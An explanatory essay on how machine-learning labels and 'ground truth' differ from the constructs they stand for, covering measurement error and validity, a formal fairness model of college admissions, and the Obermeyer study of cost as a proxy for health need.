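# Ground Truth, Dataset Labellers and the Gap Between What AI Should Measure and What Its Data Record

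## What labels, labellers and ground truth are

In machine learning, a label is the answer attached to an example, such as "spam" for an email, "wheat" for a patch of a satellite image, or "4 out of 5" for an employee. Developers train and test most systems that sort, score or predict things on large collections of labelled examples. Practitioners usually call these labels the "ground truth". The name suits some labels, such as "wheat", because someone can check whether a field contains it. But many labels stand in for something nobody can observe directly, such as how much medical care a person needs or whether a remark is offensive. A model trained on these labels also learns the differences between them and what they stand for.

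In the glossary to its guidance on AI, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), which enforces data protection law, defines ground truth, "at a high level", as "the reality a model intends to predict". It defines dataset labellers as the individuals who label training data so that an algorithm can learn from it. The algorithm learns only from the file containing the labellers' answers and has no direct access to the reality itself.

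### Learning from examples

The ICO defines supervised machine learning as training an algorithm to map inputs to outputs using correctly labelled pairs. It is a large assumption that the labels are correct. Suppose a company wants to predict which applicants will be good employees. It has files on 5,000 people it has hired. Each file contains some features (qualifications, previous jobs, day or night shift) and a manager's performance review on a scale from 1 to 5, which serves as the label. The model's predictions are poor at first. A program compares each prediction with the review in the file, computes the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it, repeating this many thousands of times. The developers then test the model on files they had set aside, again comparing its predictions with the reviews.

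Nowhere in this procedure does anyone's actual quality as an employee appear. Call that quality T and the review Y. With enough files, a sufficiently flexible model trained to minimise squared error settles on the average review among people with the same features X, written E[Y | X]. If each review equals the true quality plus some error, Y = T + e, then

E[Y | X] = E[T | X] + E[e | X].

If the managers' errors average out to zero for every combination of features, the last term vanishes, and the model can even be more accurate than the individual reviews it learned from. If managers mark night staff half a point low, the term equals −0.5 for night staff, and the model scores every night-shift applicant half a point too low. Training on another 50,000 files would only make the model reproduce that error more precisely. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, made the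 same point about data mining in general, writing that an algorithm is only as good as its data and can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers.

Performance reviews are noisier labels than most people would guess, though not especially bad by the standards of the field. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* cites a 2000 finding by Scullen and colleagues that only 21 to 25% of the variance in performance ratings is specific to the person under review.

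### From the field to the data file

The phrase "ground truth" is older than computing. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced it to a poem of 1833, where it means a fundamental truth. The technical sense seems to come from military reconnaissance. The earliest such uses that Woodhouse found are in American intelligence documents from January and February 1964. A footnote in one of them explains the term as finding out the actual state of the terrain that an airborne sensor is observing. In another, the check included hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, photographs of the target and airport logs.

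Civilian scientists used the term in much the same way. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, described flights over Purdue University's agronomy farm. When plants of one species looked different from plot to plot in the imagery, the researchers hypothesised about the cause, then asked the agronomist or farmer in charge. Even so, Hoffer reported that the term had already fallen into disfavour, partly because field data contain mistakes too, and suggested the more modest "surface observations", which didn't catch on. Joyce (1978), *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information*, is a NASA manual on collecting field data for a supervised computer classification of Landsat satellite images. Field visits were by then supplying labels to a program, and labels are still used for this purpose.

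Woodhouse thinks the term is defensible for crop mapping, where the answer is one of a few distinct categories and a person standing in the field is the best available judge. It misleads elsewhere, even in remote sensing. One study that Woodhouse discusses compared satellite measurements of how much sunlight Greenland's surface reflects with readings from weather stations on the ice. A station's instrument covered at most about 346 square metres, while a satellite pixel covered about 214,000. The station readings were accurate for the ground they covered, but they overestimated the reflectivity of the whole pixel by up to 10% because they missed variation in the wider surface.

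When the phrase moved into machine learning, it was often applied to things researchers could not go and check. The editors of *Nature Methods*, whom Woodhouse quotes, observed that satellite researchers can go and look, or send someone, but people who run algorithms on complex biological data rarely can. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, found that some researchers still use "ground truth" for the best available measurement of an external fact, while others use it for whatever labels the human or automatic labellers assigned. A third group treats disagreement between labellers as useful information and gives up on a single right answer. Research on automated Twitter accounts shows why the looser usage took hold. Nobody outside the company could say for certain how many accounts were bots, so researchers had only the labels.

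Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, go further and argue that this applies to every dataset, since people always choose what to record and how to divide it up. Their best example is a much-used collection of mushroom descriptions, labelled edible or poisonous from a field guide. The guide had a third group, of unknown edibility, which the dataset's makers combined with the poisonous group without recording which mushrooms were in it. In another case, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy; when they merged the types into 5, a new model reached 92%.

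These examples show that somebody's choices shape every set of labels, but there can still be a fact that a label gets right or wrong. A mushroom is either poisonous or not, whatever the dataset records, so someone could in principle find the mistakes. It is much less clear what finding a mistake would involve for labels such as "good employee" or "offensive remark".

### Constructs, proxies and two ways to go wrong

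Social scientists call qualities like these constructs. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the term for abstractions that researchers cannot observe and must infer from things they can, as they infer socioeconomic status from income, education and occupation. An observable quantity used in place of a construct is called a proxy, or a proxy label when a model is trained on it.

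The ICO uses the word "construct" less consistently. Annex A of its guidance, on fairness across the life of an AI system, treats "good employee" as a construct that an organisation can observe only indirectly, through reviews and sales. A little later, the ICO (2023) writes of "proxies, or 'constructs'" for unobservable qualities, and then of an "observable construct" that represents an unobservable property. The annex therefore uses the same word for the unobservable quality and for its observable proxy. From here on, "construct" means only the unobservable quality, as it does in the research literature.

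The ICO glossary is clearer on this, and it separates three "spaces". The construct space holds the variables that nobody can observe, the observed space holds the features that somebody has observed, and the decision space covers whatever the decision-maker is able to do. For the company, how good each applicant would be at the job belongs to the construct space; the reviews and application forms belong to the observed space; hiring, rejecting or offering a trial period make up the decision space. (The three also have a formal mathematical model, which the case of college admissions will bring in.)

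A label can fail to match its construct in two ways. First, the company might record the wrong quantity. If it uses sales figures to label how good each employee is, it may record sales accurately and still underrate the person who trains all the new staff, or overrate the one with the richest territory. Using the cost of a patient's care as a measure of their need for care is the same sort of substitution. Second, the company might put the right question to a person whose answer is skewed. It asks managers how good each employee is, and some managers mark certain people down. The ICO gives the example of recruiters who have systematically undermarked people from specific backgrounds, so that an AI system may reflect their bias in its labels.

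The distinction matters because the two faults need very different repairs. Making managers fairer will not improve sales figures as a label, because those figures do not depend on managers' opinions. Replacing sales figures with another column will not remove a reviewer's prejudice if the new column records that reviewer's opinion. A label can also have both faults, as when a manager gives a biased answer to a review question about last year's targets, which are not quite what the label should measure.

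### Random and systematic error

Jacobs and Wallach use a person's height to introduce measurement error. Each measurement is the true height plus an error. With a decent ruler, the errors from tilting it or misreading a mark are random and scatter around zero, so the average of many measurements converges on the true height. Heights on dating websites have a systematic error that depends on the person's sex. Men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles doesn't remove this error because the overstatements don't cancel out.

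Labels add a complication, because the item and the person labelling it can each be a source of error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the label that person i gives to item j on occasion t into four parts:

label = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t).

Here μ is the true answer, β the error caused by a difficult or ambiguous item, ρ the labeller's own standing tendency, and σ a momentary slip from tiredness or distraction. Asking the same person repeatedly cancels only σ. Asking many people also cancels ρ if their tendencies point in different directions, but not if they share the same one. β remains either way, because everyone faces the same item. Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks such as spotting hate speech, where the true answer may differ from person to person. This kind of disagreement is called human label variation and is not error.

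Purely random labelling mistakes are fairly harmless for learning. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that they preserve the expected ranking of models. Suppose each yes-or-no label has a probability η, below one half, of being flipped at random. A model that is wrong about the truth at a rate r will then disagree with the labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)r. With η at 10%, a model that errs 5% of the time appears to err 14% of the time, and one that errs 20% of the time appears to err 26%. The better model still has the lower apparent error rate, but the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 12, so developers need more examples to detect it.

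*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites estimates that roughly 5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong, but that figure doesn't show whether the errors are spread evenly. For fairness, the pattern of errors matters more than the rate. Errors concentrated on one group, such as night-shift workers, are worse than the same number scattered at random because they amount to treating that group differently.

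### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it. Jacobs and Wallach focus on test–retest reliability, which concerns repetition over time. Their example is Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model that rated teachers by their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching ability doesn't change that much in a year. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) treats random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity.

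Validity has no single test, and Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is always a matter of degree. They divide it into seven aspects, which for the company's performance reviews would come out roughly like this:

| Aspect of validity | What to ask of the reviews |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible to people who know the staff? |
| Content | Do they cover what makes a good employee, and nothing else? |
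| Convergent | Do they agree with other measures of the same quality that have already stood up to testing? |
| Discriminant | Do they track something else, such as shift or sex, more closely than they should? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that played no part in the review, such as whether customers come back? |
| Hypothesis | Do they bear out well-founded beliefs about good employees, for instance that experience helps? |
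| Consequential | What happens to people once promotions depend on the scores? |

Jacobs and Wallach leave out one kind of reliability, agreement between different people judging the same thing, because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. When people assign the labels, developers check this agreement first. Checking it is useful but can't establish validity.

Suppose two employees are equally good and both deserve a 4, but one works days and the other works nights. Three managers, all on the day shift, know the night worker mainly through the complaints waiting in the morning. Each gives the day worker a 4 and the night worker a 3, and they give the same scores a month later. Agreement and test–retest reliability are both perfect, but all three managers are wrong about the night worker, and taking the majority vote or the average still gives 3. The mushroom labels have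 the same weakness, since everyone who applies the rule "unknown means poisonous" would agree that a mushroom of unknown edibility is poisonous, even if it is safe to eat.

The usual test on held-back data won't expose this either, because the held-back labels come from the same managers. Foody (2024), in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, measured the effect in a simulation of mapping water from satellite images. The classifier actually found 85% of the water. The reference labels missed only under 4% of the water and almost never marked dry land as wet. When the classifier and the labels tended to make errors on the same cases, the measured figure rose to nearly 89%. When their errors were independent, it fell below the true figure. Testing against flawed labels can therefore overstate the accuracy of a model that has learned its labellers' mistakes, and it penalises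 a model for avoiding them.

To detect the three managers' mistake, someone would need evidence that doesn't come from them, such as how many cases each worker closed and how many of those came back. But these counts are also a proxy, and if the night shift gets the harder cases, they will be wrong about the same person.

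## College admissions: a formal model of the three spaces

A college choosing among applicants has much the same problem as the company with its performance reviews. It wants people with potential, but its data are test scores and school grades. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) used this example to define the construct, observed and decision spaces mathematically. Researchers had by then proposed many definitions of a fair algorithm that seemed to contradict one another. The paper traced much of the conflict to unstated assumptions about how the data relate to the people they describe.

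### The spaces and the maps between them

Each space is a set of points with a distance between any two of them. The construct space is CS = (P, dₚ), where P is the set of applicants and dₚ(x, y) is how much x and y really differ in the qualities that matter for the decision. One such quality in the paper is grit, roughly the ability to stick with a goal through difficulty. If only grit mattered, two applicants with equal grit would be at distance zero, whatever their grades.

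The model depends on the strong assumption that dₚ is correct. In discussing an earlier definition of fairness that relied on such a distance, Jacobs and Wallach objected that the similarity of two people is itself a contested construct, and that a phrase like "as agreed upon by society" obscures how hard similarity is to measure.

The observed space is OS = (P̂, d̂). An observation process g: P → P̂ turns each person p into a record g(p). This process includes every step that produces the applicant's file, such as taking the test or filling in a questionnaire about grit. It can add noise, combine several qualities into one number, omit some, or introduce unrelated factors.

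The decision space is DS = (O, dₒ), where O is the set of outcomes. The outcomes may be just "admit" and "reject", or a predicted performance to which the college later applies a cutoff. Ideally the college would map CS directly to DS, but in practice it can only build a function from OS to DS and hope that the results match those of the ideal mapping.

Friedler and colleagues judge each map by what it does to distances. The distortion of a map f from a space X to a space Y is the smallest number ρ(f) for which

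|d(p, q) in X − d(f(p), f(q)) in Y| ≤ ρ(f) for every pair p, q.

The distortion of g is the largest amount by which g changes the distance between any two applicants. If two applicants are 30 points apart in ability and the test puts them 110 points apart, the distortion is at least 80.

Distortion ignores groups, so the paper needs a way to compare whole distributions. Picture each group's scores as a heap of sand. The Wasserstein distance W between two groups is the least work that turns one heap into the other, counting both the amount of sand and how far it travels. For two bell curves of the same width it is simply the difference between their means. A related measure, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, compares the pattern of distances in one space with the pattern in another. From these Friedler and colleagues define group skew:

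σ = ρ(between) / ρ(within).

The numerator is the amount by which distances between groups change from one space to the other, with each group treated as a single point. The denominator is the average change in each group's own shape. The ratio is used so that a map that only rescales everyone's scores doesn't count as treating groups differently.

In the model, structural bias means that σ from construct to observed space exceeds a chosen threshold t. Direct discrimination means that σ from observed to decision space exceeds t. The whole procedure, from construct to decision space, is non-discriminatory if its σ is at most t.

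### Two assumptions

Nobody can compute σ or ρ for a map that starts in the construct space, because no one can observe that space. The college therefore has to assume something about the construct space, and Friedler and colleagues formalise two possible assumptions.

"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the distortion between CS and OS is at most ε, where ε is small, such as 0.01. Under this assumption, grades and scores, suitably combined, put applicants at the right distances from one another. This view allows for some random noise, since ordinary statistical methods can deal with it.

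"We're all equal" is the assumption that W(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) < ε in the construct space for every pair of groups Xᵢ and Xⱼ. Individuals can differ by any amount, but each group has nearly the same distribution of ability. The assumption applies only to the construct space and does not restrict g. Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading, in which the groups may differ but the college should treat them as equal, because the difference comes from things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of the local school. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

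The assumptions are compatible if every group scores alike, but *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that they contradict each other once the recorded results differ between groups.

### What each assumption buys

Friedler and colleagues use "fairness" in a narrow sense. A map f from CS to DS is (ε, ε′)-fair if

dₚ(x, y) ≤ ε implies dₒ(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′.

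Theorem 4.1 guarantees that applicants who are alike in the relevant qualities get similar decisions if "what you see is what you get" holds and the college uses an individual fairness mechanism, meaning a rule from OS to DS with low distortion. The proof adds up the errors. Suppose two applicants are within 10 points of each other in ability, the test changes distances by at most 5 points, and the prediction rule changes them by at most another 5. Their predictions can then be at most 20 points apart.

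The guarantee fails if the college must either admit or reject each applicant. With a cutoff of 1200, applicants on 1199 and 1200 are one point apart and get opposite decisions. Moving the cutoff only changes which pair it separates. Theorem 4.2 generalises this to any rule that sorts people into distinct categories and uses more than one of them. Such a rule will separate some pair of near-identical people, provided there are people close to the line on both sides. A cutoff placed in a wide gap between scores would avoid this. The college could also avoid the problem by running a lottery in which the chance of admission rises smoothly with the score. Applicants with close scores would then have close chances, though one might still get in and the other not.

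Theorem 4.3 covers "we're all equal". A group fairness mechanism is a rule that gives every group nearly the same distribution of decisions, so that W between any two groups in DS is at most ε′. If the groups are also within ε of each other in the construct space, then group skew from CS to DS is at most

max(ε, ε′) / δ.

The reasoning is that groups which start close together and finish close together can't have moved far relative to each other. δ is the size of a small random shift that Friedler and colleagues apply to every data point to keep the denominator of σ above zero. The bound therefore depends partly on a number the analyst picks. With ε and ε′ both at 0.01, the bound is 0.1 if δ is 0.1, and 1 if δ is 0.01.

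The theorem holds for any g, however inaccurate the test. But it also doesn't constrain which applicants are admitted within each group, so a college could fill one group's places at random and still meet the condition. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, notes that the worry that people could lose places to randomly chosen members of another group led researchers to propose individual fairness.

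### One set of scores, two worlds

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a college. In both groups, ability on the test's scale has a mean of 1000 and a standard deviation of 200. The test is accurate for group A, but group B's scores are all 80 points below their ability, so they average 920. The college admits everyone who scores 1200 or more.

The cutoff for group A is one standard deviation above the mean, and about 16% of the group (159 people) get in. The cutoff for group B is 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and about 8% (81 people) get in. The college turns away 78 members of group B whose ability is between 1200 and 1280, while admitting everyone in group A with ability in that range.

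The mapping g has a distortion of 80. W between the groups is 0 in the construct space and 80 in the observed space. Within each group, g preserves every distance, so ρ(within) is zero and σ is undefined until the analyst adds the random shift. A constant shortfall for one group is about the simplest form a biased test could take, though Friedler and colleagues call this case unlikely.

The remedy is to add 80 points to each score in group B. Both groups then have an admission rate of 16%, and all 78 people who were wrongly rejected are admitted.

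Now suppose the test is accurate for everybody and the 80-point gap is real. Group B's ability averages 920, and the original admission rates of 16% and 8% were correct. Adding 80 points to group B's scores wrongly admits 78 people whose ability is between 1120 and 1200, the same number of wrong decisions as failing to correct a spurious gap. Someone from group A with a score of 1190 is turned away while someone from group B with 1125 gets in.

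If the number of places is fixed, the mistake also harms identifiable people. With 240 places and the 80-point adjustment, the cutoffs become about 1235 for group A and 1155 for group B. About 39 people from group A, with scores between 1200 and 1235, lose their places to 39 people from group B with scores between 1155 and 1200. If the test under-measures group B, the newcomers' ability is between 1235 and 1280 and they are all stronger than the people they replace, but if the gap is real, they are all weaker.

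The paper's general results follow the same pattern. A group fairness mechanism is unfair to individuals under "what you see is what you get", and an individual fairness mechanism discriminates under structural bias, even if the groups really differ. For example, if the true gap had been 40 points and the test had doubled it, taking scores at face value would have given group A twice the advantage it deserved.

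### Why the scores cannot settle it

The college sees the same file in every one of these cases: two bell curves, with means of 1000 and 920. For group B,

recorded mean = true mean − shortfall of the test,

and the college knows only the left-hand side.

| True mean of group B | Shortfall of the test | Recorded mean | Right correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 80 | 920 | add 80 |
| 960 | 40 | 920 | add 40 |
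| 920 | 0 | 920 | none |
| 1040 | 120 | 920 | add 120 |

Testing more applicants would not help the college choose between the rows. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey of methods for ranking people fairly, conclude that nobody can independently verify the maps out of the construct space, so a designer has to assume something about them. They cite a substantial gap in real data from 2015, when white test-takers averaged 534 on the maths section of the SAT, the American admissions test, and Black test-takers averaged 428.

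Evidence from outside the scores can help, but it depends on further assumptions. Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that some SAT verbal questions work differently for African-American test-takers. That is a reason to doubt the test, but comparing questions with one another will not reveal a shortfall spread evenly over all of them. The college could also track which of its students graduate, but it would learn nothing about the applicants it rejected, and graduation is also a proxy. Binns points out that students from a disadvantaged group may face further obstacles after they arrive, which would lower their results whatever their potential.

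We are left with a judgement of plausibility, which can still be a good one. Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model that consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more poor and non-white pupils. They grant that better teachers might have avoided those schools, but think it far more likely that the scores reflect social inequality. They base this on knowledge of American schools that isn't in the scores.

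### Replies and refinements

Friedler and colleagues revised their model in *The (Im)possibility of Fairness* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2021). The new version has four spaces, because it separates features from decisions and gives each a construct and an observed form. For example, how well a student will do at college is a construct, and its observed form is the student's grade average after the first year. The four-space model suits the problem of labels much better, since a label belongs to the observed decision space and can be wrong even when every feature is right. If the labels are selectors' past decisions, the selectors need checking. A designer can also mix the assumptions, trusting the features while assuming that groups are equal in the outcome. Fairness measures that compare error rates across groups rely on "what you see is what you get" for the labels, because they count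 errors against the recorded outcome.

Several researchers rejected the choice between these two extremes. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, think neither assumption is likely to hold in practice, and use a number α for the fraction of the recorded disparity that is real. It ranges from 0, where the groups are equal, to 1, where the whole recorded gap is real. In the example the gap in admission rates is 7.8 percentage points, so at α = ½ a model is allowed a gap of up to 3.9 points. They also calculated how guessing α too low limits accuracy. If the college requires equal admission rates when the whole gap is real, its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can be at most 96.1%. If half the gap is real, the limit is about 98%. Guessing α too high allows models that exaggerate the true difference.

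The algorithm in *Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) has a similar parameter, θ. It runs from 0, where scores stay as they are, to 1, where every group has the same distribution, partway between the originals. With equal-sized groups, θ = 1 would move both means in the example to 960. The decision-maker can also set θ to satisfy a US legal rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. In the example, this ratio rises from 51% at θ = 0 to 80% at a θ of about 0.67. That setting would satisfy the rule whether or not the test was biased. As with α, the decision-maker has to choose θ on grounds other than the scores.

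Binns disputes a different part of the account, the pairing of individual fairness with trust in the data. Suppose an admissions panel concludes that adversity costs one group an average of 100 SAT points. It can then treat an applicant from that group with 1500 as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600, and apply individual fairness to the adjusted scores. The 80 points added to group B's scores in the worked example are an adjustment of this kind. Such an adjustment has the same justification as equalising admission rates. Binns argues that the real disagreement is over what caused the gap, and that individual and group fairness measures can each reflect either answer.

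In a more hostile reply, *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, Poe and El Mestari (2023) argue that the conflict between accuracy and equal outcomes is a fact about the world and does not depend on anyone's worldview. If groups differ in the population, an accurate model will reproduce the difference, and a model can remove it only by misrepresenting the world. This is right if the 80-point gap is real. But if the test under-measures group B, adding the points makes decisions more accurate about ability, and they look less accurate only when checked against the faulty scores. Poe and El Mestari's remedy for inaccuracy is a more representative sample or a more robust model, but neither would help here, because the college has already tested every applicant and the error is in the scores.

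They make a better point when they say that denying all differences between groups means denying that unfairness exists. If bad schools do any harm, some of the people who attended them will have learned less. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, account for this by adding a potential space, for what people could have become, before the construct space, which they reserve for the abilities people have. They call group differences that arise between potential and ability "life's bias", and those that arise between ability and record "measurement bias". So group B might have been equal at birth, average 920 now because of worse schooling, and take a perfectly accurate test. The file would again look the same. Adding 80 points would then misstate what applicants can do today, and whether the college should add them anyway is a question about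 justice.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) approaches the same problem with a causal diagram, which someone still has to draw. It uses the diagram to compare people by the features they would have had if group membership had not influenced them.

Hertweck and colleagues doubt that knowing the cause of a gap between groups is enough to decide whether to equalise their selection rates. They imagine a disease that is more common in one group because poverty forces its members to live near polluting factories, and a treatment with unpleasant side effects. A perfect predictor would select that group for treatment more often. Equalising the rates would mean leaving sick children untreated or treating healthy ones, even though the difference results from injustice. In their other case, which they admit is less clear-cut, rescue drones search a flooded city and its suburbs.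 Sending nearly all the drones to the crowded centre saves the most lives, but it gives the group that lives there perhaps ten times the chance of rescue. They think people in the suburbs have a claim to more equal chances, even though there is no measurement error and injustice did not determine where they live.

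## Health spending as a label for health need

The college in the previous case had one set of test scores and little to check them against, but hospitals hold diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings as well as what each patient cost, so a researcher can compare one measure of need with another. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* for a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They found that its label accurately recorded spending on patients, when it should have recorded their need for care.

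### The programme and the score

Health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Predicting who would benefit most is a hard causal problem, because nobody can see how the same person would do both with and without the programme. Health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest need benefit most, so they only have to predict need.

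The algorithm takes a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label is the patient's total medical spending the following year. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year. The news outlet Government Technology identified the product as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum developed.

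The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it sent their details to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. All were insured, about 71% by commercial insurers and the rest by Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people.

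### Right about cost, wrong about illness

The main test was calibration. A score R is calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

The result depends on the choice of Y. With cost as Y, the score performed similarly for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the score only against cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

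The score did badly when judged against illness. At its 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Judging by earlier research, the differences in blood pressure and blood sugar implied differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

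Both results can be true because Black and White patients at the hospital generated different costs for the same illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each condition leads to $6,300 of spending a year on a White patient and $5,000 on a Black patient. If a model correctly predicts $24,000 of spending for both, the White patient has 3.8 conditions and the Black patient has 4.8, yet the programme treats their needs as equal. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, since the prediction is already exact. Removing race from the features would not help either, because the difference is in the label.

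Average spending does not reveal the problem. Black patients at the hospital cost more than White patients, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, but they were also much sicker, averaging 1.90 conditions compared with 1.20.

The study did not establish why spending was lower for Black patients than for equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that even insured patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children, and that distrust and discrimination also play a part. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. In the hospital's own data, Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which is consistent with delayed treatment.

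### From 17.7% to 46.5%

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to show how the skew affected places on the programme. They compared White patients just above a threshold with Black patients just below it, and swapped a pair whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

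The study's most quoted figure, 46.5%, is easy to misread. The swaps behind it relied on how many conditions each patient turned out to have that year, information no algorithm would have in advance. They also only replaced White patients with Black patients, never the reverse. The figure therefore measures the size of the disparity and doesn't predict what a better model would do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly states that changing the label from cost to illness would have produced the 46.5%. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label in a separate experiment, the effect was considerably smaller.

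### Three labels, one method

For this experiment, the researchers trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same training method and the same features, which again excluded race. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table gives the results for the patients in each model's top 3%.

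| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

(The new cost model's 14.1% differs from the commercial score's 17.7% partly because it learned from this hospital's patients and not from a national dataset.)

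Changing one column of the data nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models' predictive performance as similar, which is a little generous for total cost. The patients selected by the conditions model accounted for 12.1% of spending, about a quarter less than the 16.5% for those selected by the total-cost model. On avoidable costs, which better management of an illness might prevent, the conditions model was only half a percentage point behind.

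### The doctors and the manufacturer

The score was only part of the process, since doctors also decided whom to enrol. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Optum called the study's conclusion "misleading", saying that the cost model was one of many factors in choosing patients and that the doctor's expertise was the most important.

The hospital's enrolment records can be used to check how much difference that expertise made. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked the same number at random from each band of the risk score, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Picking the people with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%, and using predicted conditions instead of the commercial score would have given 29.2%. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters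 that the simulations left out, such as which clinic a patient attended. The comparison therefore isn't purely a test of the doctors' judgement, but there is little sign that they were correcting the score.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same features and training process, and the excess fell 84% to 7,758 conditions.

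This is strong evidence that the problem extended beyond one hospital. It is a bit weaker as evidence for the remedy, because the measure of success was a count of chronic conditions and the new label was partly a prediction of health. A model will usually look better when it is judged by a measure that resembles its label. Obermeyer and colleagues were working unpaid with the company and hoped the company would include the improvements in a future version.

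### How good is the replacement?

A chronic condition enters the count only if the patient sees someone who records it. If Black patients have worse access to care, the count will miss more of their illness, just as cost does. Suppose doctors recorded all of White patients' conditions but only 90% of Black patients'. Black patients at the threshold, with 4.8 recorded conditions, would then actually have about 5.3, and the gap would be 1.5 conditions instead of 1.

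This possibility would make the true disparity larger, so it doesn't undermine the finding about the original score, but it does limit the remedy. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (2024) gives a similar example from diabetes. A model that learns from whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the disease may underestimate the risk in groups with less access to doctors. Coots, Linn and colleagues avoided this by using a survey that gave participants a blood test. The Obermeyer study also had blood tests, which are a better check than diagnoses, but a hospital has results only for the people it tested.

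The hospital must also choose what to check the new model against. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, sets three requirements for any measure of need used in an audit. The measure must not depend on the training label or the features behind it, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, and it must come from outside the model's data pipeline. Chronic conditions could serve to audit a cost model, although they may not meet the third requirement because the algorithm already uses diagnoses as features. Once chronic conditions become the label, they also fail the first requirement. The hospital then needs another measure, such as blood tests given to a random sample of patients, to find out what the new label misses.

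In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the study's public data in more detail. These records are synthetic, generated to resemble the originals while protecting patients' privacy, so the results may not hold exactly for the real population. The researchers trained one model to predict cost and another to predict the number of conditions, then estimated how many conditions each model's predictions implied. The cost model underestimated the number of conditions by about 0.6 more for Black patients than for White patients. With the model trained to predict conditions, this gap fell to 0.13.

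They also found that the cost model overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a gap the original study had not looked for. The health model showed no such gap. A developer who checked the cost label only for race would have missed this error, which was similar in size to the racial one.

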